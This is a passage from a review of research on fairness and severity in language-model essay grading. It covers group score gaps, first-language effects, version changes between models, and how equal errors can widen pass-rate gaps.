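A group that averages 4.3 with human raters gets a predicted 3.22, almost exactly what GPT-4o gave Asian American students, even though this imaginary grader doesn't respond to ethnicity. The slope of 0.7 is illustrative and wasn't estimated in the study. The slope would have to be about 0.58 to produce an extra loss of a full quarter-point.

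Compression also predicts that groups with lower human averages lose less, but the data fit this prediction less well. White and Black students were about half a point apart in the reading-based essays. If the same was true of the independent essays, a slope of 0.7 would make their shortfalls differ by about 0.16, yet the article reports a shortfall of about 0.9 for both groups. Rounding could hide some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

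Group averages can't show whether compression explains the gap, but comparing Asian American students with others whose essays got the same human score could. If GPT-4o gave both groups the same average at each human score level, compression would explain the gap. If it still scored Asian American students lower, it would be responding to something else in their writing. Random error in the human scores slightly favours a higher-scoring group in this comparison, so a remaining penalty would be fairly convincing.

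Another approach is to put both sets of scores on a common scale before comparing them. In *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026) express each score as its distance from the average of its set, measured in that set's standard deviations. They do this because a difference in scale can distort results for a group whose scores sit in one part of the range. In the example above, Asian American students score 0.6 of a point above average with human raters and 0.42 above with the machine. If the standard deviation of the machine's scores is also 0.7 of that of the human scores, the two leads are equal on the common scale.

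Compression still harms students. In the example, an excellent writer of any background loses more than a point, which would matter if there were a fixed pass mark or a prize for top essays.

A second test of GPT-4o suggests that the prompt affected the result. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, gave the model one sample essay for each score and told it what percentage of essays received that score. It then scored about 5,200 ASAP 2.0 essays that were not public, so it could not have seen them in training. GPT-4o still gave mostly 3s and 4s, and no 6s. But its averages were close to the raters' for every group, and for Asian and Pacific Islander students the difference was not statistically significant. The essays also differed from those in the ETS study, so the prompt may not be the only reason the results differed, but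 GPT-4o evidently doesn't penalise Asian American students under all conditions.

Burleigh and colleagues also highlight that GPT-4o scored Black students 0.71 standard deviations below Asian and Pacific Islander students, which they call a moderate difference. Human scores differed in the same direction, so this gap is not evidence that the model added a bias. Burleigh and colleagues suggest comparing essays of equal quality as a next step.

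### What a model can tell about the writer

A grader can treat second-language writers differently only if their essays show signs of their first language. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested whether GPT-4o could detect such signs and whether its scoring errors were related to them. They used 5,592 independent PERSUADE essays on six topics. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and scored the essay after seeing three scored examples. For either guess, it could answer "uncertain".

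GPT-4o gave a definite answer about first language for 99% of essays but about gender for only 8%. Averaged over the topics, those answers were right 82% of the time for language and 92% for gender. On five of the six topics, between 93% and 97% of writers were native speakers, so answering "native" every time would have been more accurate than GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better than that constant guess only on distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. On summer projects, it was wrong about roughly 115 writers. Only 26 writers in that set were non-native, so it mistook at least 89 native speakers for non-native ones.

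Yang and colleagues then used a regression to relate the scoring errors to the writers' first language and to whether GPT-4o had guessed it. A correct guess went with smaller errors for native speakers but larger errors for non-native ones. The key result, an interaction of 0.502, is the difference between those two changes. The coefficients imply these average errors, in points on the six-point scale:

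| | GPT-4o guessed right | GPT-4o guessed wrong or was unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The paper doesn't state whether a positive error means that GPT-4o was too harsh or too lenient, so these errors don't necessarily mean lower scores. Some averages for single topics are negative, which shows that the errors have a direction.

The interaction also doesn't show that recognising a writer as non-native causes the error. GPT-4o scored the essays in a separate session, without access to its earlier guess. The non-native writers it identified probably had the most visibly non-native English, and their essays may be harder to score for other reasons. The essays may also be weaker, and a grader that compresses the scale makes different errors on weak essays than on strong ones. The regression did not hold the human score constant, so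 it can't separate these explanations.

The samples were also small, with only 26 to 60 non-native writers in five of the six essay sets. The researchers gave extra weight to the rarer group, so on summer projects each non-native writer counted for about as much as 33 native ones, and a few unusual essays could change the result. The interaction was significantly positive on three topics, significantly negative on one and not significant on two. The most reliable figure is the 0.720 for distance learning, which had 374 non-native writers. The pattern on that topic is probably real, but it is uncertain whether it extends to other topics. Gender made little difference to the errors.

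Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, looked for the same kind of information inside a fine-tuned grader. They trained XLNet, a 2019 language model, on about 12,400 PERSUADE essays and tested it on another 10,356. They then replaced the trained grader's final step, which turns its internal numbers into a score, with one that predicted the writer's group from the same numbers. They kept the rest of the grader fixed.

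For most groups and topics, the predictions were only weakly better than chance, with a kappa below 0.4. The exception was again distance learning, where predictions from the grader's internal numbers identified English learners with a kappa of 0.75. A separate model trained only to identify English learners reached 0.77 on that topic, so the grader had kept nearly all the available information.

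Some of that information may be essay quality, since human raters gave English learners lower scores on average. Kwako and Ormerod also point out that a model can encode a fact about the writer without using it to set the score. The two studies show that a grader can detect from an essay that its writer is still learning English, but not that it takes points off for this.

Kwako and Ormerod found that, among students whose essays had the same human score, XLNet scored Black students 0.07 standard deviations lower than White students, and girls 0.06 higher than boys. It scored English learners and students from low-income families 0.10 lower than their classmates, but those differences were not statistically significant.

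### First language and TOEFL scores

Most school collections include too few English learners for firm conclusions, and those learners have many different first languages. TOEFL11 avoids both problems. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 480 TOEFL essays about two topics not in TOEFL11, then tested it on all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays. The model scored in half points up to 5, and Gayed converted these scores to the collection's low, medium and high bands. The bands matched the human ones for 78% of essays, with a kappa of 0.70.

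Among essays in the same human band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was widest among medium essays, at 0.33 points, compared with 0.30 among high essays and 0.21 among low ones. It also affected which bands the model assigned. The model moved about 44% of the East Asian group's high-band essays down to medium, but only about 21% of the European group's. In the low band, it moved 34% of the East Asian group's essays up, compared with 52% of the European group's.

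Gayed checked whether the mix of writers' languages in the 480 training essays caused the gap. It seems not to have, because Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their bands and Spanish speakers above it. This check doesn't cover the human scores on those essays, which could have taught the model a bias. Scoring the same essays with the untuned version of Gemma would help show whether the gap came from the underlying model.

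Gayed offers two explanations for the gap and can't choose between them. The model's scores may reflect features of the writing that the rubric doesn't cover, or the bands may be too broad. The high band runs from 4 to 5, so if German speakers in it mostly deserved a 5 and Japanese speakers mostly deserved a 4, an accurate grader would give the two groups different scores.

Gayed's published figures offer some support for both. These are five of the 11 languages, with the gap in standard deviations from the average score for the same band:

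| First language | Essays that humans rated low | Essays that humans rated high | Gap from band average |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.4% | 61.2% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 2.6% | 58.4% | +0.29 |
| Italian | 14.9% | 28.5% | −0.01 |
| Korean | 15.4% | 23.0% | −0.34 |
| Japanese | 21.2% | 17.1% | −0.34 |

Across all 11 languages, the gap correlates at 0.94 with the share of essays that humans rated high. Hindi speakers, who are not in the European group, did well with both the human raters and the model. Broad bands would produce this pattern, since a stronger group tends to sit higher within each band.

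The main evidence against that explanation comes from Italian and Korean speakers. Their essays fell into the three bands in similar proportions, yet the model scored the Korean speakers a third of a standard deviation lower. Broad bands can't easily explain such a large difference between two groups of similar strength. Most likely, real differences in quality explain part of the overall gap and the model itself adds to it.

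Gayed also cites an earlier study in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 overrated German speakers more than French, Spanish or Chinese speakers. The pattern is therefore less likely to be specific to Gemma, but the earlier study used essays from the same collection, so broad bands could have affected its result too.

### Young English learners and an older engine

Some schools already use older scoring software and need to know whether a language model would be fairer. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 with Project Essay Grade, which now combines more than 800 language features with deep learning. The four systems scored 541 essays by third and fourth graders in one American district, many of them English learners. The rubric had six parts and a total score from 6 to 30.

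With only a rubric and an instruction to reason step by step, the three language models agreed poorly with the human scores. Their kappas ranged from 0.30 to 0.46. When the prompt also described the age group and included five scored essays, kappa rose to between 0.60 and 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the older engine. The researchers used this better prompt to compare the groups:

| Grader | Kappa, English learners | Kappa, other students |
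|---|---|---|
| Project Essay Grade | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The older engine had the largest gap between the groups, but its scores were the closest to the human scores on English learners' essays. A school that chose a grader only for its small gap would get less accurate scores for everyone.

The older engine's errors were 0.69 of a point larger for English learners than for other students, while the language models' errors were about the same size for both groups. When Huang and Wilson held the human score constant, English-learner status explained a further 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in the language models' errors, which was statistically significant, and 0.6% for the older engine, which was not. They conclude that language models have a subtler bias that remains after allowing for proficiency. But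 the effect is small, and the older engine may well have it too, because 0.6% is so close to 0.9%. These percentages also don't show which group benefits.

Oketch, Lalor and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?*, found only small gaps in scoring between groups of adults and older students. They tested eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, on about 2,500 pieces from a Cambridge exam for learners of English. For most types of writing, scoring errors were similar between Asian and non-Asian writers, and between writers aged 25 or under and older ones. Differences of up to 5% appeared in commentaries and in pieces that made suggestions. Openly published models were no less fair than closed ones.

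That is mildly reassuring, but these graders were not very accurate. Even with scored examples in the prompt, their scores correlated with human scores at only 0.20 to 0.58. The "Asian" category also includes writers with very different first languages, so opposite errors for, say, Hindi and Korean speakers could cancel out.

### Adding synthetic essays

If a fine-tuned grader does badly on a small group because it was trained on few of that group's essays, adding more might help. Collecting essays is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues at ETS tried generating them. They trained a separate small language model for each of seven PERSUADE topics, first on student essays alone and then on those essays plus others that GPT-4 or GPT-4o had written for each score level.

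The models trained only on student essays tended to score Asian and Pacific Islander students higher than the human raters did, whereas GPT-4o had scored them lower. On an essay question about driverless cars, the difference was more than 0.2 standard deviations, twice the usual limit. Adding synthetic essays to the training data reduced it to about 0.1. Each topic's test set had only 15 to 43 students from this group, so chance alone could shift any single figure by 0.1 standard deviations or more. But the improvement appeared on all seven topics, which makes it more credible.

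The researchers also estimated which words influenced the scores most. For Asian and Pacific Islander students, these included "driverless", which came from the question, and connecting words such as "cause" and "so". The model gave a 3 to one essay that a human had scored 1, apparently because the essay kept repeating "driverless" and "car". After the models also trained on synthetic essays, the influential words were much the same for every group. This suggests that the original models partly scored essays on vocabulary instead of argument, although the method can't show whether changing a word would raise or lower the score.

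Badola and colleagues tried a more targeted version. They showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o essays by students of one racial group, had the models guess the group, and then had them write new essays in the same style. The guesses were poor. GPT-4 favoured "Asian" and GPT-4o favoured "White", whichever group's essays they had seen. The researchers nevertheless trained graders with the new essays, keeping those that followed a right guess separate from those that followed a wrong one. The table gives the standardized mean difference, where a positive number means that the machine scored higher than the humans:

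| Training essays | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students only | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Plus GPT-4, right guess | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Plus GPT-4, wrong guess | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Plus GPT-4o, right guess | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Plus GPT-4o, wrong guess | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Adding the synthetic essays mostly reduced the grader's leniency, though Badola and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in bias. The original grader was too generous to all four groups by nearly the same amount, with a difference of only 0.02 between the highest and lowest figures. The change did not make the groups' treatment more equal, as that difference grew to between 0.03 and 0.07. White students' scores also moved closer to the human ones, even though the researchers had added no synthetic essays for them.

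The researchers don't know why the method worked. Essays that followed a wrong guess helped at least as much as the others, so the method did not depend on imitating a group's writing. Synthetic essays may be an inexpensive way to correct a grader that scores too high overall, but the evidence that they remove a difference between groups comes mainly from the small samples of Asian and Pacific Islander students.

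### Where the results agree

| Study | Grader | Groups | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Zhang, in The Hechinger Report | GPT-4o, no examples | Asian American and other students | Asian American students lost about 0.2 of a point more, relative to human scores |
| Burleigh and colleagues | GPT-4o, with examples | Black and Asian or Pacific Islander students | Black students 0.71 standard deviations lower, with human scores differing in the same direction |
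| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o, with examples | Non-native and native speakers | Larger errors for non-native writers when GPT-4o identified them (interaction 0.502) |
| Huang and Wilson | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | English learners and others | 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in errors, direction not given |
| Oketch and colleagues | Eight open and closed models | Asian and other writers, younger and older | Mostly little difference, up to 5% on two types of writing |
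| Kwako and Ormerod | XLNet, fine-tuned | Black and White students, girls and boys | Black students 0.07 standard deviations lower, girls 0.06 higher |
| Gayed | Gemma 3, fine-tuned | European and East Asian first languages | European group 0.21 to 0.33 of a point higher within a band |
| Zhang and colleagues | Small fine-tuned models | Asian or Pacific Islander students | More than 0.2 standard deviations above human scores on one topic |
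| Badola and colleagues | Small fine-tuned model | Four racial groups | All 0.14 to 0.16 above human scores, almost no difference between groups |

The sizes of these differences can't be compared directly, because some are in points, some are in standard deviations and some aren't adjusted for essay quality. For Asian writers, the results also conflict in direction. GPT-4o without examples was harsher on Asian American students than on others, while the small fine-tuned models were more generous to them. The Hechinger Report describes two older graders that were also too generous to Asian writers. One was e-rater, which overrated TOEFL essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, possibly because some writers had memorised well-organised paragraphs that human raters recognised as off-topic.

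If graders inherited a bias from widely shared web text, and prompts and tuning didn't change it, most of them should be biased in the same direction. The conflicting results suggest that each grader's training, prompt and use of the scale matter at least as much, though any particular grader could still have an inherited bias. The evidence on second-language writers is more consistent. Several studies found some difference, but only Gayed's clearly shows which writers are disadvantaged. The newest models in these comparisons date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

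### When the human scores are the problem

All of these studies treat human scores as the correct answer, although random error in those scores can by itself make an unbiased grader look biased. For PERSUADE, Zhang and colleagues give a correlation of 0.75 between two raters' scores for the same essay. About a quarter of the variation in one rater's scores is therefore noise. On average, an essay's real quality lies a quarter of the way back from its score toward the average for the writer's group. Among essays with the same human score, an unbiased grader would then show a gap of about

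(1 − 0.75) × difference between the groups' average human scores

In Kwako and Ormerod's figures for PERSUADE, White students average 3.42 and Black students 3.12, so the expected gap is 0.25 × 0.30, or about 0.08 of a point. Girls average 3.43 and boys 3.20, which gives about 0.06. Since a standard deviation in these essays is roughly one point, these are very close to the gaps of 0.07 and 0.06 that the study found. If the published scores combine two raters' judgments, they contain less noise, and the expected gaps fall to about 0.04 and 0.03. In either case, much of the machine's apparent magnification of group differences could come from comparing an accurate machine with imprecise raters.

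More raters would reduce random error but would not remove a bias they share. The raters for ASAP 2.0 were trained to avoid bias, and their scores still differed by the students' race. Burleigh and colleagues think unequal schooling may explain the difference, but they can't exclude bias among the raters.

Fine-tuned graders are especially likely to copy such a bias. According to *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), fine-tuned models reach a kappa of 0.78 to 0.80 with human scores on ASAP 2.0, compared with 0.745 between two humans. The best of several openly published models given only instructions reached about 0.6. The fine-tuned models have evidently learned what the raters have in common, which would include any shared prejudice.

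Differences in essay length can make it hard to tell whether human raters or GPT-4o scored more accurately. Kwako and Ormerod report that essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students in PERSUADE averaged 504 words, compared with 427 for White students and 393 for Black students. Human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. If they gave too much credit for length and GPT-4o gave less, GPT-4o would seem harsh on Asian American students even though it was correcting a human error. But the raters were right, and GPT-4o scored the essays too low, if the extra words contained better evidence. The ETS averages are consistent with both explanations.

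New ratings could help decide between them. Experts who had not seen the original scores could judge a sample of essays from each group, with separate marks for argument and language. For TOEFL11, Gayed suggests a second rating of this kind, or access to the raters' original half-point scores, to show whether German speakers score higher within each band. Measurement specialists also use anchor items, questions they have good reason to believe are free of bias, to find students of equal ability without relying on the disputed scores. PERSUADE has no such items, and in 2024 Kwako and Ormerod knew of no public collection that had them.

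## Model severity, version changes and their effect on groups

A grader can also score everyone too low, regardless of their group. This can still cause more students from one group to fail than from another.

Measurement specialists have studied errors of this kind in human raters for about a century. Severity is a rater's tendency to score low or high. The halo effect, described earlier, can lead a rater who admires an essay's argument to overrate its spelling. Drift is a change in a rater's standard over time.

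### Separating the rater from the writer

A low score can mean a weak writer, a hard question or a harsh rater. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, gives each of these its own term. For neighbouring scores k − 1 and k,

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = ability − task difficulty − rater severity − difficulty of the step up to k

where P(k) is the chance that the writer gets score k. Suppose the other terms cancel out for some essay, so that a rater of zero severity is as likely to give it a 4 as a 3. For a rater whose severity is 1, the logarithm is −1, and the odds of a 4 against a 3 fall to 0.37 to 1. If the essay gets one of those two scores, its chance of the 4 is now 27% instead of 50%. When raters mark overlapping sets of essays, software can estimate all the terms together and work out what each writer would have got from an average rater.

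According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), testing specialists treat an automated grader as another rater and expect evidence of its agreement, severity and fairness. The standard Rasch model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each is equally severe with everyone. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls these assumptions unrealistic in many settings. A rater who is harsh only with dialect speakers breaks the second assumption, and a single severity figure would average that harshness across all writers, so an auditor has to test for group bias separately.

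### Twelve models as raters

The most thorough study of language models as raters is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher. Sunkavalli had 12 models from four companies score 2,377 essays, at least three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 came from ASAP, an English collection from 2012. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting any scores, which makes it harder to report only favorable results, although no outside body confirmed when they were written.

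ENEM essays get a total from 0 to 1,000. These are five of the 12 models:

| Model | Average score compared with humans | Correlation with humans | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

The most lenient and the harshest model differ by 219 points on the same essays, yet all 12 correlations lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, as in the earlier five-essay example. Severity affects kappa, but its size can't be read from kappa, since Llama 3.3 and Opus 4.6 have similar kappas and differ by 177 points.

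The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual raters. The claim that Sonnet 4.6 is 189 points too harsh is therefore less certain than the 219-point spread, which doesn't depend on the human scores. The English essays allow a better comparison with people because two trained raters scored each one. The raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with one pair of raters exaggerates the contrast, but the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters on a matched measure of spread.

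Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with humans. The correction swapped 16 pairs of models in the ranking, but the largest swap involved a kappa difference of 0.029, and chance could produce differences of up to 0.107. Severity therefore had no demonstrable effect on the choice of model, although the test could not have detected differences smaller than about 0.11.

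The models' severity also varied with the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, the models averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest. Random error in the human scores inflates these figures, because some essays reach the top fifth by luck. For a fairer test, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the models with the other rater. The models still narrowed the gap between weak and strong essays on two of the four essay sets, but they did not narrow it on the third and widened it on the fourth.

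### Repeated scores and halo

Averaging several scores from the same model did little to improve them, because the models were already consistent with themselves after one or two scorings. Averaging also doesn't correct severity. If five scores are all 100 points too low, their average is too. Sunkavalli had predicted that the best model would come as close to a trained rater's scores as another trained rater does, but it did so on only one of the four English essay sets.

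Sunkavalli's result for halo reversed during the study. Halo was measured by how strongly a model's five ENEM marks moved together after allowing for the writer's ability. The correlation was 0.26 on average, compared with 0.15 for the human raters, which narrowly met the standard set in advance for excess halo. But the human figure came from the English essays, which have a different rubric. When the models marked those essays under the same rubric as the raters, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone rater. Sunkavalli treats the question as open, partly because the second check might not have been run if the first result had been in the expected direction.

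### When the supplier changes the model

Human raters drift gradually, but a language model's standard can change overnight when the supplier replaces it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays:

| Change | Shift in average score | Change in kappa (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.025 to 0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
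| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.122 to 0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −0.013 to 0.030 |

All five shifts in severity were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family. Agreement with humans, measured by kappa, also clearly moved in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement stays the same. Llama was the exception, and a school that watched only kappa could have missed its fall of 71 points.

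All the models ran on one hosting service, so part of each shift may come from the service's software rather than the model. Schools that use hosted models face the same uncertainty. They can also suddenly lose access to a model, as Sunkavalli did when Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable between the Portuguese and English stages.

Newer models differ even more from older ones when they rate research papers. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had models rate papers from 1 to 4, as conference reviewers do. The share of papers that got a 3 or 4 fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5, and by 53 between Gemini 3.8 Flash and a Gemini 4 model. OpenAI's models were strict in every version. Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers did not remove the gap between versions, as Opus 4.6 then favoured 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 favoured 12%.

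Part of the change is that Opus 5.5 finds more faults than Opus 4.6. After software rewrote their critiques in neutral language, the median number of weaknesses listed per paper was 27 for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model judged that the text of the papers supported most of the weaknesses in both sets. The stricter scores may therefore come from closer reading, but they still change who passes.

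A new version can also stop distinguishing good work from bad, and adding or subtracting points can't correct this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a judge of proposals, it gave a single score to 93% of them, and 59% of the top-rated group changed.

### How an equal error widens a gap

Suppose a test has a pass mark of 2.5. Accurate scores in one group average 4.0 and in another 3.0, and both groups have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A grader that takes half a point off everybody has these effects:

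| Grader | Stronger group passes | Weaker group passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 93% | 69% | 24 points |
| Half a point too harsh | 84% | 50% | 34 points |
| Half a point too lenient | 98% | 84% | 14 points |

The harsh grader wrongly fails everyone whose accurate score lies between 2.5 and 3.0. That range is close to the weaker group's average, so it contains 19% of that group but only 9% of the stronger one. Students with the same accurate score lose the same half point whichever group they are in, so the conditional score difference is zero. The grader is therefore unbiased by the definition of measurement bias, but a student from the weaker group is about twice as likely to fail because of its error.

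A harsh grader doesn't always widen the gap between groups. If the same test awards a distinction at 4.5, 31% of the stronger group and 7% of the weaker group earn one under accurate scoring. Under the harsh grader, 16% and 2% do, so the gap narrows from 24 percentage points to 14. The effect depends on how many people in each group have scores close to the cutoff.

The half point in this example is small compared with real version changes. Scores fell by 0.74 of a standard deviation of the human scores from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. A shift of that size would cut the pass rates in the example to 78% and 41%, a gap of 37 percentage points. Parents and teachers would see a sudden drop that was larger for one group, even though the students wrote as well as before and the grader had not become more biased.

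### Correcting and monitoring severity

If an error is the same for everyone, adding the missing points removes it and restores the original pass rates. After the main analysis, Sunkavalli tested this remedy on the ENEM essays by measuring each model's average gap from human scores on a few essays, called anchors, and using that gap to correct its scores on the others. The models' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Matching the spread of the scores as well as the average lowered it to 154. Most of the possible gain comes from a small number of anchors, but a large error remains because the models also rank the essays differently from humans.

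The effect on passes and fails was greater. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by the human scores. After correction with 100 anchors, that share fell to 10%, but the model wrongly passed another 16%. About a quarter of the results were still wrong, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models is fit to decide passes without human help. Some of those errors may be the human raters', because the ENEM scores are an imperfect standard.

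A correction for one version doesn't fit the next. If a school graded with Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next, the second class would appear to score 133 points lower than an equally good first class. Correcting each version separately, with 100 anchors per version, removed this false decline on average and left an error of less than 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

A school can detect such a change by having both versions score the same essays and comparing the results. With 20 essays, this method detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of cases. The 19-point shift between the two Opus versions required about 100 essays. Monitoring kappa was less effective, detecting the 133-point fall 77% of the time with 20 essays, and it doesn't show whether scores have gone up or down.

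Requesting each mark separately can partly reduce halo. When Sunkavalli did this for all five marks, the correlation that indicates halo fell in five of the six models tested, and in a typical model it dropped from 0.31 to 0.16. None of these tests involved student groups, because neither essay collection records who the writers were.

### Undergraduate work at three universities

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) examines how far a result from one university applies to another. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments that staff had already marked out of 100. The researchers tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, chose the most accurate prompt for each model, and tested it on the rest.

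| University | Best single model | Kappa | Average machine mark minus human mark, across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | −4.2 to −1.1 |
| Nottingham | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | −3.7 to −0.8 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.33 | −3.4 to −1.8 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest kappa of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities. The models' combined marks differed from the human mark by an average of 8.3 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge. Differences in the mix of grades explained only 0.4 points of this 3.1-point gap between the universities. The rest came from larger errors at Manchester Metropolitan on work in the same grade band, which could reflect the assignments, the students' writing or the local markers.

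No prompt was best for all three models. Including the university's full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points and did not help the other two. Warning the models against bunching marks in the middle of the scale did not improve any model's accuracy.

All three models spread their marks less widely than human markers did. A 10-point difference between two assignments in human marks corresponded to a difference of only 2.5 to 3 points in machine marks. Noise in the human marks explains some of this, but probably not all. Even if two human markers' scores correlated at only 0.47, the low end of the range that Corsi and colleagues use as a benchmark, a perfectly accurate marker would still show a difference of 4.7 points.

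Adding 3.9 points to Claude's marks raised its kappa from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Stretching the marks to match the spread of human marks raised kappa further, to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.6 points because it magnified the model's mistakes along with the real differences. A supplier could advertise a better kappa for a grader whose marks are further from the right ones for most students.

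A second model may be a poor check on the first. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were unrelated. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes by the human markers, since three accurate models would all differ from a mistaken marker in the same direction. Each assignment had only one human mark, so the study can't separate shared model errors from marker mistakes.

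Corsi and colleagues found that assignments with more complex sentences tended to get higher marks from the models, but found no such link in human marks. Language measures and the university together explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks, but only 11% of the variation in human marks. Since such language features vary with language background and schooling, a grader that rewards them could favour some groups. The study had no data on groups, so it could not test this.

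### Why the direction does not carry over

Other studies found that models mark too high. One is *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* by Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), which Times Higher Education reported under the headline *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026). GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each marked 50 first-year bioscience essays under four sets of conditions. In seven of the eight combinations of model and conditions, the average machine mark was above the human average of 66.1, though in one of the seven the difference could be due to chance.

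The general tendency predicts little about how a model will mark in a particular use. GPT-5.1's marks averaged 3.6 points below the human markers' when it was given only the essay and the rubric, but 7.3 points above them when the researchers submitted the essays one after another in the same chat. A teacher who pastes a whole class's essays into one conversation could therefore get marks about 11 points higher than a colleague who opens a new chat for each essay, even with the same model and rubric. Kay and colleagues suspect that the model adjusts its standard as it sees more essays, but they did not analyse the order of the marks.

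Models also differ in how severely they grade the same work. Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, had five models, now old, mark 67 Italian psychology essays on a 30-point scale. The human average was 26.3, compared with 25.6 for Mistral and 29.1 for Claude 3.5. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a language model was the most lenient scorer and an older machine-learning system the strictest, with human raters in between.

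The same model can be lenient on one set of essays and severe on another. In Sunkavalli's study, Llama 3.3 was the only lenient model on the Portuguese essays, but it scored all four sets of English essays below the human raters. Sunkavalli used a differential-functioning analysis to test whether each model's severity relative to human raters changed between the two collections, and found a change for five of the 11 models. Across all 11, the changes ranged from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations. The collections differ in language, scale, type of essay and raters, so the analysis can't show which difference mattered. The rubric alone could account for much of the change, because asking for one overall score instead of five separate marks on the same Portuguese essays moved severity by −0.79 to +0.41. In English, rewording the rubric changed which models were harshest.

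How severe a model appears also depends on the quality of the students' work. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, the models on average marked work that humans had placed in the 50s 2.9 points too high, and first-class work 11.9 points too low. The same grader with the same prompt would therefore look lenient in a class of mostly weak essays and harsh in a class of mostly strong ones. A supplier's severity figure from another university may have the wrong sign for a new customer, who could then wrongly predict whether the grader will widen or narrow the gap between groups at the pass mark.

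## Grading professionals: teachers, researchers and job applicants

Language models also score professionals, who can lose a publication or a job over a low score. American public schools rate teachers' lessons, partly to coach the teachers and partly for evaluations that affect their careers.

### Sixteen models and one set of lessons

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons from four American school districts. Each of the seven tasks came from a rubric that schools or researchers already use. The tasks included rating how well the teacher manages behaviour and how well the teacher gets to the root of a pupil's mistake. Each model received three prompts: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a version with more detail from the rubric. Trained experts had already rated the same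 lessons from video.

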